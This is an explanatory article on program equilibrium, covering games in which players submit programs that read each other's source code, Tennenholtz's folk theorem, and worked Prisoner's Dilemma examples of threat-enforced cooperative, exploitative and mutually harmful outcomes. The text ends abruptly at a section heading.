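# Threat-backed equilibria in games between programs that read each other's source code

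## Program games and conditional threats

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the source code of the other programs and then acts on the player's behalf. Game theorists study this setting because it changes which agreements players can enforce. A player can write a program that cooperates with certain programs and punishes all others, and this can stabilise outcomes that would be unstable in an ordinary game. Some of these outcomes are good for everyone, while others heavily favour one player or leave all players worse off than necessary.

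### The running game

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. A game with two players and two actions each fits in a small table. One player, Row, picks a row and the other, Column, picks a column. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates (C) | Column defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates (C)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
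| **Row defects (D)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives a computing example in which two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both would rather have both spaces open than both closed, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other opens theirs.

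Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions, such as "cooperate with probability one half". They judge a mixed strategy by its average payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to C drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since either player could switch to D and get 5 instead of 3. For mixed strategies, suppose Column cooperates with probability *q*. Row then averages 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, which is always positive. The same holds for Column, so (D,D) is the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1 when both could have had 3. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's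 Dilemma*, adds that defection is also the cautious choice because it guarantees at least 1, while cooperation might bring 0.

### Handing the choice to a program

The table above is the base game. In the program game built on it, Row submits a program *p*₁ and Column submits a program *p*₂. Each program takes the other's source code as input and returns C, D or a probability of each. Player *i* receives *u*ᵢ(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)), the base-game payoff from the two outputs, in the notation of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one while the others stay fixed.

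If the only programs available were "always cooperate" and "always defect", nothing would have changed. But a program can also use what it reads. Consider this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

When both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 3. If Column submits anything else, even a program that differs by a single space, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 1. Column therefore has no reason to change, and by symmetry neither does Row. This is the simplest exact-match program, one that plays the agreed action only when the other program's text matches a specified text, and otherwise punishes. It makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of a game played once. Both players submitting "always defect" remains an equilibrium too, because neither can do better by changing alone.

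The program checks the other program's text rather than the other player's action. This matters because a commitment that responds to an action, such as "I will do whatever you do", may not determine an outcome. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) points out that if both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma commit to matching each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to mismatching, no outcome fits. The paper also gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper's remedy is to make each commitment respond to the other commitment as written, and to require that every possible pairing yields a definite action. In a program game, the fixed text that each program responds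 to is the other's submitted source code.

A program must still finish running. Tennenholtz uses a small language without loops, so every valid program halts. Oesterheld allows programs that may not halt, but assigns a default action, such as D, to any that don't. A program also needs a way to refer to its own text. It can receive that text as an input, or it can be a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code.

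Two further assumptions matter more, because the equilibrium falls apart without them.

The code that the other program reads must be the code that runs. If Row could display the exact-match program and secretly run "always defect", Column's program would find the expected text and cooperate, leaving Row with 5 and Column with 0. Column would foresee this and have no reason to trust the display. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, the Carnegie Mellon University researcher Caspar Oesterheld gave a plausible example of real disclosure, in which a charity that uses an AI system to decide its donations could publish the source code it deploys. The charity could also publish nothing, in which case this reasoning would not apply.

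The other assumption is that the owners submit their programs at the same time, so neither sees the other's program before choosing, although the programs respond to each other. If Row could instead submit first and show its program to Column, Row might submit one that cooperates half the time if Column's program is "always cooperate" and defects against everything else. Column would get (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 by submitting "always cooperate" and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Row would get (3 + 5)/2 = 4 if Column cooperated. Simultaneous submission removes this advantage of going first, but it does not by itself rule out lopsided equilibria.

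### How low punishment can push a player

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) explain in *Program equilibrium* that players in a repeated game can punish a defection in later rounds. A one-shot game has no later rounds, but a program that reads the other program's source code can detect a deviation in the text and punish it in the same round.

How much can such punishment achieve? The punishment level, or minimax value, is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible. For player *i*,

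*v*ᵢ = min over the others' mixed strategies of [max over *i*'s actions of *u*ᵢ].

The inner part of the formula gives the payoff from player *i*'s best reply to each thing the others might do. The others then choose whatever makes that payoff smallest.

In the running game, whatever the probability *q* that Column cooperates, Row does best by defecting, which earns 1 + 4*q*. Column minimizes this by setting *q* = 0, so Row's punishment level is 1, and by symmetry Column's is too. No threat inside this game can push a player below 1, because defecting always earns at least that much.

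Payoffs are feasible if some combination of the players' strategies produces them. They are individually rational if they give every player at least the punishment level. A few cases from the running game show that neither property implies the other.

| Payoffs (Row, Column) | Feasible? | Individually rational? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | Yes: both cooperate | Yes |
| 1, 1 | Yes: both defect | Yes, exactly at the limit |
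| 4, 1.5 | Yes: Column cooperates, Row does so half the time | Yes |
| 5, 0 | Yes: Row defects on a cooperator | No: Column gets less than 1 |
| 4, 4 | No: the two payoffs never add up to more than 6 | Yes |

No player would stay in an equilibrium that gave them less than their punishment level, because they could get more whatever the others did. This rules out 5,0 but not 4,1.5, even though Column gets half as much there as under mutual cooperation. By the folk theorem for program games, every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least their punishment level is the outcome of some equilibrium.

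### Threats and promises

The "otherwise, defect" line in an exact-match program is a conditional threat, which is a commitment to harm another player unless that player does as demanded. The "cooperate" line is a promise. Slantchev (2014) distinguishes a threat, which is a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes, from a promise, which is a pledge to benefit an opponent who goes along with them.

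The classic treatment is Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). It distinguishes a threat to do something one would have no wish to do when the time came, such as ramming a car that fails to yield or calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour, from a statement that may only describe what one would want to do anyway, such as a firm's announcement that it will cut its price if a competitor does. In the first, harder case, the threatener gains if the other side believes the threat and only loses by carrying it out. The threatener doesn't have to act if the threat works, whereas someone who makes a promise has to keep it when it succeeds.

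Schelling also distinguishes threats from promises by who can cancel the commitment. A promise is a commitment to the other party, who may release the promiser from it. A threat would be useless if the victim could cancel it, because the victim would do so at once.

In the running game, the promise is harder to keep than the threat. If Column has defected, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so Row would punish Column anyway. If Column has cooperated, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so Row gives up 2 by keeping the promise. Schelling describes a game with this structure, in which neither player can threaten anything worse than the outcome each can already secure, and both lack a way to make enforceable promises. When he lowers one player's payoff at that fallback outcome, that player needs a commitment that is "both a promise and a threat".

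In the running game, threats that would also hurt the threatener arise once the players disagree about terms. Suppose Row demands the 4,1.5 outcome, and Column will agree only to 3,3. If Row carries out the threat to defect, both get 1, whereas Row gets 3 by backing down. A person in Row's position would be strongly tempted to back down, and Column can see this, so Column has good reason to hold out. Schelling observes that once a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo it, since it no longer serves any purpose. The victim can anticipate this, so any loophole the victim sees in the threat makes it less believable, and Schelling advises leaving the threatener as little discretion as possible.

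People have found various ways to commit themselves. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 might make an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. The buyer would then refuse to pay more than $16,000. Schelling also discusses agents whose instructions are visible to the other side and difficult or impossible to change. But he thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to make such commitments. Most available methods were ambiguous or uncertain, and worked only some of the time.

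Submitted code is very similar to the agent with unchangeable instructions. The program's terms are exact, the other program can read them, and the owner cannot reconsider later. Row's program defects if the other program's text differs from the expected text, however much Row might regret it. It also carries out Row's promise to cooperate with the expected text, even though defecting would give Row a higher payoff. Code thus removes the problem of a person changing their mind, though theorists dispute whether this is enough to make every such threat credible.

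It leaves other difficulties unsolved. Schelling imagines two bargainers who each commit to a demand by signing a letter, which binds the signer immediately but reaches the other party only later. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are stuck with incompatible demands. Owners face the same danger when they submit programs simultaneously. A threat also works only if its target responds to it. Schelling notes that being obstinate or out of reach of messages can protect a person from threats, provided the threatener knows about it before committing. The counterpart in a program game is a program that ignores the other's code. If Column submits "always defect", no threat in Row's program will change what it does, but if Row has already committed to punishing it, the punishment hurts both players.

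### Where the idea came from

Schelling showed why a player might want to make a conditional commitment, but such commitments still had to be defined without circularity. Nigel Howard's *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971) defined them in layers, which he called metagames. One player chooses a rule for responding to the other's action, the other chooses a rule for responding to that rule, and so on.

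The running game shows why more than one layer is needed. Row has four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, match Column, or do the opposite of Column. If Row matches, Column does best to cooperate, but if Column simply cooperates, Row does better by always defecting. With another layer, Column chooses a response to each of Row's four rules, and can cooperate against "match" and defect against the other three. Row then gets 3 from matching and at most 1 from anything else, and Column would fall from 3 to 1 by defecting against "match", so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the complexity of this construction may explain why it led to few applications.

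R. Preston McAfee replaced the layers with programs in an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". A program can take any program as input, including a copy of itself, so nobody has to decide in advance which player's rule ranks above the other's. McAfee showed that a program could recognise its own copy and cooperate with it. J. V. Howard, who is not the Howard who developed metagames, reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's paper only shortly before his own went to print in 1988.

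In J. V. Howard's version, an imaginary tournament, players cannot recognise one another as individuals but can read one another's programs. He credits the idea to the economist Ken Binmore. Howard's entrant, MIRROR, cooperates with copies of itself and defects against everyone else. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five of "always defect" each play every other entrant once. With the running game's payoffs, a defector earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR earns 3 against each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 17.

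A program cannot recognise copies of itself by storing its complete text, because the stored text would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solved this by storing only the first half of the program as quoted text. The program checks that its opponent begins with that text and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks. An appendix implements this in 37 lines of BASIC. Howard also noted that two different programs could recognise each other but not themselves, so the method does not require identical players. He already saw that the method was fragile, since adding a few spaces to a program makes it a different type that will not cooperate with the original.

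Ariel Rubinstein returned to the idea in 1998 and extended it beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld records that both Rubinstein and Tennenholtz proved folk theorems for games between programs of this kind. Tennenholtz named the subject and gave it its standard definition in 2004. He traced the idea to John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design, in which a program is both instructions to execute and a file that other programs can read. He also extended the construction to any number of players and to mixed strategies. In this version, each program checks the text of all the others and holds a lone deviator to the punishment level.

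## Computing which outcomes a threat can enforce

Tennenholtz's folk theorem determines exactly which payoffs players can hold in place with threats written into programs. Take a base game with *n* players, each with finitely many actions, and pick a target payoff *w*ᵢ for every player *i*. Some program equilibrium gives the players these payoffs if and only if

- the players have mixed strategies that produce the payoffs when each player randomises independently (the payoffs are feasible), and
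- every *w*ᵢ is at least player *i*'s punishment level *v*ᵢ (the payoffs are individually rational).

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states the theorem in this form. Tennenholtz announced the same equivalence, but his written proof only shows that players can enforce such payoffs. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) points out that his theorem leaves open whether some program equilibrium gives a player less than the punishment level, and rules this out in its own related model. A short argument also rules it out for Tennenholtz's programs, but the argument depends on what those programs can do.

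### A language in which every program halts

Tennenholtz's language has very few instructions. A program can store a mixed strategy in a variable, test a condition with IF, THEN and ELSE, and choose an action with DO, which ends the program. In the running game, DO(1,0) means "cooperate", DO(0,1) means "defect", and DO(½,½) means "cooperate or defect with equal probability".

The conditions only test whether two things are equal. P1 and P2 stand for the texts that players 1 and 2 submitted, MY PROGRAM stands for the text in which it appears, and MY INDEX stands for the number of the player who submitted that text. The exact-match program for mutual cooperation takes one line:

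`IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0) ELSE DO(0,1)`

The language has no loops and no instruction for running another program. Execution only moves forward through the text, so it must end. One can confirm that a program always chooses an action by checking that every branch reaches a DO. Tennenholtz discourages faulty programs by giving anyone who submits one a very low payoff. Without these restrictions, two programs that simulate each other could each wait forever for the other to finish, as Fortnow (2008) explains in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*. Fortnow instead allows arbitrary programs and lowers payoffs as running time increases.

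The name MY PROGRAM also takes care of self-reference. The program doesn't contain a copy of its own text, because the computer supplies the text when it reaches the name. In a language without such a name, the author needs a trick like Howard's half-quoted program. Peters and Szentes borrow theirs from mathematical logic. They give every possible text its own number, known as its Gödel code. A contract that cooperates only with contract number 5,012 would recognise its own copies only if its own number happened to be 5,012, and changing the number in the text would change the text's own number too. They therefore start from a template with a blank, *x*:

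*Cooperate if the other contract is what you get by taking text number x and writing x into its blank. Otherwise, defect.*

Suppose this template is text number *t*. Replacing *x* with *t* gives the finished contract. To apply it, a reader takes text number *t*, which is the template, and writes *t* into its blank. This produces the finished contract again. The contract therefore cooperates only with its own copies, although it contains just a number from which a reader can reconstruct it.

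### Why exact-match programs can hold the target

Start with two players. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be mixed strategies that produce the target payoffs *w*₁ and *w*₂. Let *m*₁ be a strategy with which player 1 holds player 2 to the punishment level *v*₂, and let *m*₂ be the strategy with which player 2 holds player 1 to *v*₁. Both players submit this text:

*If P1 = P2, player 1 plays s₁ and player 2 plays s₂. Otherwise, player 1 plays m₁ and player 2 plays m₂.*

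The program uses MY INDEX to select its player's role, so the players can submit identical texts even if the target requires them to act differently. The proof that this is an equilibrium has four steps.

1. If both players submit the text, the texts match. The programs play *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the players get *w*₁ and *w*₂.
2. If player 2 submits any other text, the texts differ, and player 1's program plays *m*₁ whatever the new text contains.
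3. Against *m*₁, each of player 2's actions earns at most *v*₂. A mixed strategy earns an average of what the actions earn, so it cannot earn more than *v*₂ either.
4. Since *w*₂ is at least *v*₂, player 2 gains nothing by changing. The same reasoning applies to player 1.

### Why no program can hold a player lower

In Tennenholtz's language, a program in a two-player game can test only whether the other program's text equals its own. So in any program equilibrium, whether or not it uses exact-match programs, player 1's program has one response to an identical text and one response, *d*₁, to every different text.

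Player 2 can submit a program that always plays the best reply to *d*₁. If its text matches that of player 1's program, player 2 can add a redundant STOP to make it different. Player 1's program then plays *d*₁, and player 2 gets the highest payoff available against *d*₁, which is at least *v*₂ by the definition of the punishment level. No equilibrium can therefore give player 2 less than *v*₂, because player 2 would gain by switching to this program.

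The argument extends to more players. Player *i* submits a program whose text differs from all the others. This fixes what the other programs do, and player *i*'s program plays the best reply.

In a richer language this argument could fail, because the other program might analyse the best-reply program and respond to it differently. With two players, the same conclusion still follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees player 2 a mixed strategy that earns at least *v*₂ on average whatever player 1 does. Player 2 can submit a program that plays this strategy unconditionally, and player 1 cannot push the average payoff below *v*₂ by analysing its code.

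Other models secure the punishment level by letting players decline to commit. Peters and Szentes's contracts restrict each player to a set of actions, from which the player chooses later. A player can always offer a contract that excludes nothing and then choose a best reply to what the others' contracts lead them to do. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues let a player choose an action without committing, and the other player's commitment cannot depend on that action.

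### From the proof to a procedure

The proof doubles as a method for building an equilibrium:

1. Find each player's punishment level, and a strategy with which the other player can enforce it.
2. Choose target strategies that give every player at least that much.
3. Write a text that plays the target strategies if the submitted texts match and the punishing strategies if they don't.
4. For each player, calculate the best payoff available against the punishment and check that it doesn't exceed the target payoff.

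With two players, finding a punishment level means solving a zero-sum game in which the punisher tries only to minimise the other player's payoff. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues note in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) that this is computationally easy. The punisher may have to randomise. Suppose player 2 wins 1 by choosing the same side of a coin as player 1 and loses 1 otherwise. If player 1's program always punishes with heads, player 2 can choose heads and win 1, but if the program picks a side at random, player 2 averages 0.

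When the target is mutual cooperation in the running game, each player gets 3, the punishing action is D, and the punishment level is 1 for each player. The procedure therefore yields the one-line program above. A player who submits any other text faces D and gets at most 1 instead of 3.

The lopsided target of 4 for Row and 1.5 for Column needs only one change to the text. If the texts match, player 1 now plays DO(½,½) and player 2 still plays DO(1,0). If Row's program kept cooperating half the time, defection would earn Column (5 + 1)/2 = 3, twice the target payoff. But Column can't make its program defect without changing the text, and then Row's program always defects and Column gets at most 1.

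Row might also want to cheat by cooperating less than half the time. In an ordinary game played once, nobody could tell from a single action whether Row had used the agreed probability. In the program game, the probability is part of the program's text, so if Row writes a different one, the texts no longer match and Column's program defects.

### The enforceable region of the running game

Suppose Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*. Averaging over the four cells of the payoff table gives

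Row's payoff = 1 − *p* + 4*q* − *pq*

Column's payoff = 1 − *q* + 4*p* − *pq*.

If *q* = 1, Column always cooperates, Row gets 5 − 2*p*, and Column gets 3*p*. Each reduction of 0.1 in *p* raises Row's payoff by 0.2 and lowers Column's by 0.3. Column needs at least 1, so 3*p* ≥ 1 and *p* must be at least 1/3. Row can therefore get at most 5 − 2/3 = 13/3, or about 4.33.

| Row cooperates with probability | Column cooperates with probability | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Enforceable? |
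|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3, 3 | Yes |
| 2/3 | 1 | 3.67, 2 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 1 | 4.33, 1 | Yes, exactly at the limit |
| 1/4 | 1 | 4.5, 0.75 | No: Column can secure 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.25, 2.25 | Yes |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 1.29, 1.29 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | Yes |

On a graph with Row's payoff on one axis and Column's on the other, the feasible payoffs fill a four-sided figure whose corners are the payoff pairs in the original table: (3,3), (5,0), (1,1) and (0,5). The enforceable payoffs are the part of this figure where both players get at least 1, which is a smaller four-sided figure with corners at (1,1), (13/3,1), (3,3) and (1,13/3). One can test a pair (*w*₁, *w*₂) without finding *p* and *q* by checking that both payoffs are at least 1 and that neither 3*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ nor 2*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ exceeds 15. The pair (4,2) is not enforceable because 3 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 16.

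The region includes outcomes that are worse for both players than mutual cooperation, such as a payoff of 2.25 each, and outcomes that strongly favour one player. The same threat, mutual defection, enforces all of them.

At the corner (13/3,1), Column gets exactly the punishment level, so it is indifferent between complying and submitting "always defect". This is still an equilibrium, but it relies on Column to break the tie in Row's favour. If Row's program cooperates with probability 0.4 instead, Row gets 4.2 and Column gets 1.2, so Column strictly prefers to comply.

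Real computers also can't represent every probability. Tennenholtz mentions that a machine with *k* binary digits can specify probabilities only to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ. With eight digits, the smallest available probability that is at least 1/3 is 86/256. Row then gets about 4.328, slightly less than 13/3.

In the running game, independent randomisation reaches every average of the four payoff pairs, but this isn't true of all games. Kalai and colleagues describe two firms that each decide whether to enter a market. If only one enters, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both enter, each gets 1, and if neither enters, each gets 0. If the firms randomise independently and expect equal payoffs, neither can average more than 25/9, or about 2.78. They could average 5 each by using a shared lottery to choose which one enters, but the theorem as stated above doesn't cover such lotteries.

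### Punishment by several players

With more than two players, a program has to identify the deviator and play its part in punishing that player. Tennenholtz's program stores a table of strategies for this. The entry X(*i*, *j*) is what player *j* does to punish player *i*, and X(*j*, *j*) is what player *j* does if everyone complies. The program compares its own text with player 1's, then player 2's, and so on. At the first mismatch, it plays its part in punishing the player whose text differs. If it finds no mismatch, it plays its part in the target.

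Cooper and colleagues give a three-player game in which the punishers need each other. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can leave the others' payoffs alone, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. Now suppose player 2 defects:

| Player 1 | Player 3 | Player 2 gets |
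|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Cooperates | 11 |
| Takes 3 from player 2 | Cooperates | 8 |
| Does nothing | Defects | 8 |
| Takes 3 from player 2 | Defects | 5 |

Player 2 prefers complying only if both of the others punish. Player 1 must also know whom to take from, since taking from player 3 would reward player 2. Player 1 can identify the deviator immediately by comparing texts, because only the deviator's text is different.

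If two players deviate at the same time, Tennenholtz's program punishes the one with the lower number. Peters and Szentes's contracts punish only when exactly one player deviates and otherwise play the target. The theorem holds under either rule, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time. The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium withstands two players who agree to change their programs together.

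Punishers may also do worse if they cannot coordinate their random choices. Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game...*, illustrate this with two lovers and a duenna, or chaperone. Each lover goes to a bridge or a cottage, and the duenna goes to one of them to stop the lovers from meeting. The lovers succeed only if they choose the same place and the duenna chooses the other.

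Suppose the lovers choose independently, going to the bridge with probabilities *x* and *y*. If the duenna waits at the cottage, they succeed with probability *xy*. If she waits at the bridge, they succeed with probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). She can choose the place that gives them the smaller probability, which is never more than 1/4. If the lovers could secretly toss one coin and both follow it, they would succeed half the time wherever she waited.

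Suppose the duenna is the deviator, the lovers are the punishers, and her payoff is the probability that she prevents the meeting. The lovers can hold her payoff to 1/2 if they coordinate, but only to 3/4 if they randomize independently. A target that gave her 0.6 would therefore be enforceable only with coordination. The theorem uses the independent level because each of Tennenholtz's programs makes its own random draws. A two-player game has only one punisher, so the two levels are the same.

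With three or more players, the claim that nobody can be pushed below the independent punishment level also depends on the restricted language, which limits what a program can do with the text it reads. If the lovers' programs could analyse the duenna's code, and her program went to the bridge with some fixed probability, both could calculate which place she was less likely to choose and go there. They would then meet without her at least half the time, using her code to coordinate instead of shared random numbers.

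Finding the punishment level also becomes much harder with a third player. Borgs and colleagues prove that even approximating it closely is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their proof turns a map-colouring puzzle into a game. Two players each name one of *n* places on a network and one of three colours for it. The third player wins if they guess a place that one of the other two named, if those two give the same place different colours, or if those two give neighbouring places the same colour.

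If the network has a valid three-colouring, the two players can follow it and name places at random, which limits the third player's chance of winning to 1/*n*. If it has none, the third player can always win with probability at least 1/*n* + 1/(3*n*²). Calculating the punishment level accurately would therefore show whether a valid colouring exists.

This is less of an obstacle for someone writing a threat than it might seem, because the punishment only has to leave the deviator with no more than the target payoff, even if a harsher punishment exists. The writer can check this by calculating what each of the deviator's actions would earn against the punishment. The hard cases are targets so close to the punishment level that only a nearly optimal punishment will do.

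### One extra space

Suppose both owners want mutual cooperation and agree on the one-line program, but Column's copy has an extra space after THEN. Each program compares the two texts, finds that they differ, and defects. The owners get 1 each instead of 3, although neither tried to cheat and the two programs follow the same rule.

This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that matching texts form an equilibrium but not that the players will arrive at them. Cooper and colleagues imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different version of the program. The two versions would defect against each other.

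Oesterheld compared the exact-match program with four others that cooperate by proving something about their opponent or by running it. With suitable settings, all four cooperate with one another. The exact-match program defects against all four, and they defect against it, except that one of them has a small built-in chance of cooperating.

In the running example, a mismatch does limited damage because the exact-match program defects whenever the texts differ. Its owner therefore always gets at least 1, as much as "always defect" guarantees. If punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, owners may not have this protection, and an accidental mismatch can leave both worse off than if neither had written a threat.

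A program's author could loosen the comparison, for instance by deleting all spaces first, but this handles only the differences the author thought of. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, generalised Howard's self-recognising program to one that also recognises similar programs, provided that a computer can decide which programs count as similar.

It would be more natural to check whether the other program behaves the same way, however it is written. But van der Hoek and colleagues point out that this is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every pair of programs. Peters and Szentes's contracts can refer to what another contract does rather than how it is worded, because Peters and Szentes allow contracts that no computer could carry out in every case.

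## Finding equilibria that exploit one player or harm both

In one enforceable outcome of the running game, Row cooperates with probability 0.4 and Column always cooperates. Row gets 4.2 and Column gets 1.2. Compared with mutual cooperation, Row gains 1.2 and Column loses 1.8.

To enforce this, both owners submit the same text, with Row as player 1:

`IF P1 = P2 THEN (IF MY INDEX = 1 THEN DO(0.4,0.6) ELSE DO(1,0)) ELSE DO(0,1)`

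An owner who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing.

Column has to threaten Row to get even 40% cooperation, although Column is the one being exploited. Suppose Column instead submits "always cooperate", and Row submits a program that cooperates 40% of the time with that text and defects against all others. Column has no reason to change, but Row could earn 5 instead of 4.2 by switching to "always defect".

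Column's threat can be much milder than Row's. If Column's program punishes by cooperating with probability *q*, Row can get 1 + 4*q* by defecting. That is no more than the 4.2 Row gets by complying as long as *q* is at most 0.8, so Column only needs to defect a fifth of the time. Column gets only 1.2 by complying, so if Row's program punishes by cooperating with probability *p*, deterring Column requires 1 + 4*p* ≤ 1.2, which means Row must defect at least 95% of the time.

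The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion as threatening to make someone worse off than they would be by default unless they hand something over. It suggests that the default might be what the threatener would do if they were only maximising their own payoff. In the running game that means defecting, and mutual defection gives Column 1. Column gets 1.2 in this equilibrium, so by this definition Row is driving a very hard bargain rather than extorting Column. To push Column below 1, Row needs a way to do more harm than defecting does.

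### Adding an attack

Suppose each player can also attack (A). An attacker gets −1 and the victim gets −3, whether the victim cooperates or defects. If both attack, each gets −4.

| | Column: C | Column: D | Column: A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, −1 |
| **Row: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, −1 |
| **Row: A** | −1, −3 | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

In an ordinary one-shot game, nobody would attack, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium.

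In the program game, however, Column can punish Row by attacking. Row then gets −3 by cooperating or defecting and −4 by attacking back. This is Column's harshest punishment, so Row's punishment level falls from 1 to −3, and so does Column's. Programs can now enforce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least −3.

These include full exploitation, in which Row defects, Column cooperates, and the payoffs are 5 and 0. The numbers after DO now give the probabilities of C, D and A:

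`IF P1 = P2 THEN (IF MY INDEX = 1 THEN DO(0,1,0) ELSE DO(1,0,0)) ELSE DO(0,0,1)`

Column gets 0 by submitting this text and at most −3 by submitting any other. Column doesn't need to threaten Row here, because Row already gets the highest payoff in the table. Column could instead submit "always cooperate", provided Row's program expected that text.

The same method can enforce an outcome that harms both players. If Row's DO(0,1,0) is replaced with DO(0,0.1,0.9), Row attacks 90% of the time and otherwise defects, while Column still cooperates. Row averages 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, and Column averages 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 0 = −2.7. Both would prefer mutual defection, but if only one owner changes their text, the other program attacks with certainty and that owner gets at most −3.

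Row keeps attacking Column, even though each attack also lowers Row's own payoff, only because Column's program would attack Row for submitting a different text. If Column cooperated unconditionally, Row would defect every time and get 5.

| Row plays | Column plays | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Enforceable without A? | Enforceable with A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C 40%, D 60% | C | 4.2, 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
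| D | C | 5, 0 | No | Yes |
| A 90%, D 10% | C | −0.4, −2.7 | Not possible | Yes |
| A 75%, D 25% | A 75%, D 25% | −2.94, −2.94 | Not possible | Yes |
| A | A | −4, −4 | Not possible | No |

The owners aren't forced into any of these outcomes, since mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the program game. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which players don't randomise carries over to the program game, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. But the bad outcomes remain possible even when commitment is voluntary, since the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues for voluntary commitments covers all the same payoffs in two-player games.

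### The punisher's costs

The equilibrium with payoffs 5 and 0 would not exist without the attack action, even though no player ever attacks in it. Anyone working out what programs can enforce therefore has to consider every way the players could hurt each other, including ways no one would use in the ordinary game.

The punishment level depends only on the victim's payoffs, not on how much the attacker loses by attacking. Suppose an attacker lost 100 instead of 1. A victim would still get −3 at best, so Row could still enforce 5 and 0. The attacker's loss matters only for attacks that the programs carry out when their texts match. If Row attacked 90% of the time and lost 100 with each attack, Row would average −89.5, and the programs could no longer enforce the destructive outcome.

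*Factors of extortion scenarios*, by contrast, treats the threatener's cost as one of the main influences on whether extortion works. In its example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. The essay then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to retaliate, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. The harm to Bob falls from 20 times the harm to Alice to 4.4 times, and the essay concludes that extortion has become less feasible.

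By the folk theorem, Alice can enforce the payment with or without Bob's button, because Bob loses less by paying than by refusing. The two analyses differ because, in a Nash equilibrium, each player is certain what the other will do. Alice never expects to press her button, so she doesn't mind how much she would lose by pressing it. The essay's approach seems more useful for judging which threats people are likely to make, since real threateners are rarely so certain.

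If Row has even a little doubt about which program Column has submitted, the threat once again lowers Row's expected payoff. Suppose Row's program exploits the text "always cooperate" and attacks everything else, but there is a 10% chance that Column has submitted "always defect". Row averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 4.4. Row would average 4.6 by submitting "always defect", which makes no threat. Row would therefore drop the threat, and Column would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

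This doesn't happen if Column's usual submission is the matching text with its own threat, because Column's threat gives Row a reason to keep threatening Column. Row still averages 4.4 by keeping the text, but if Row dropped its threat, Column would attack 90% of the time and Row would average −2.6.

### Are these threats empty?

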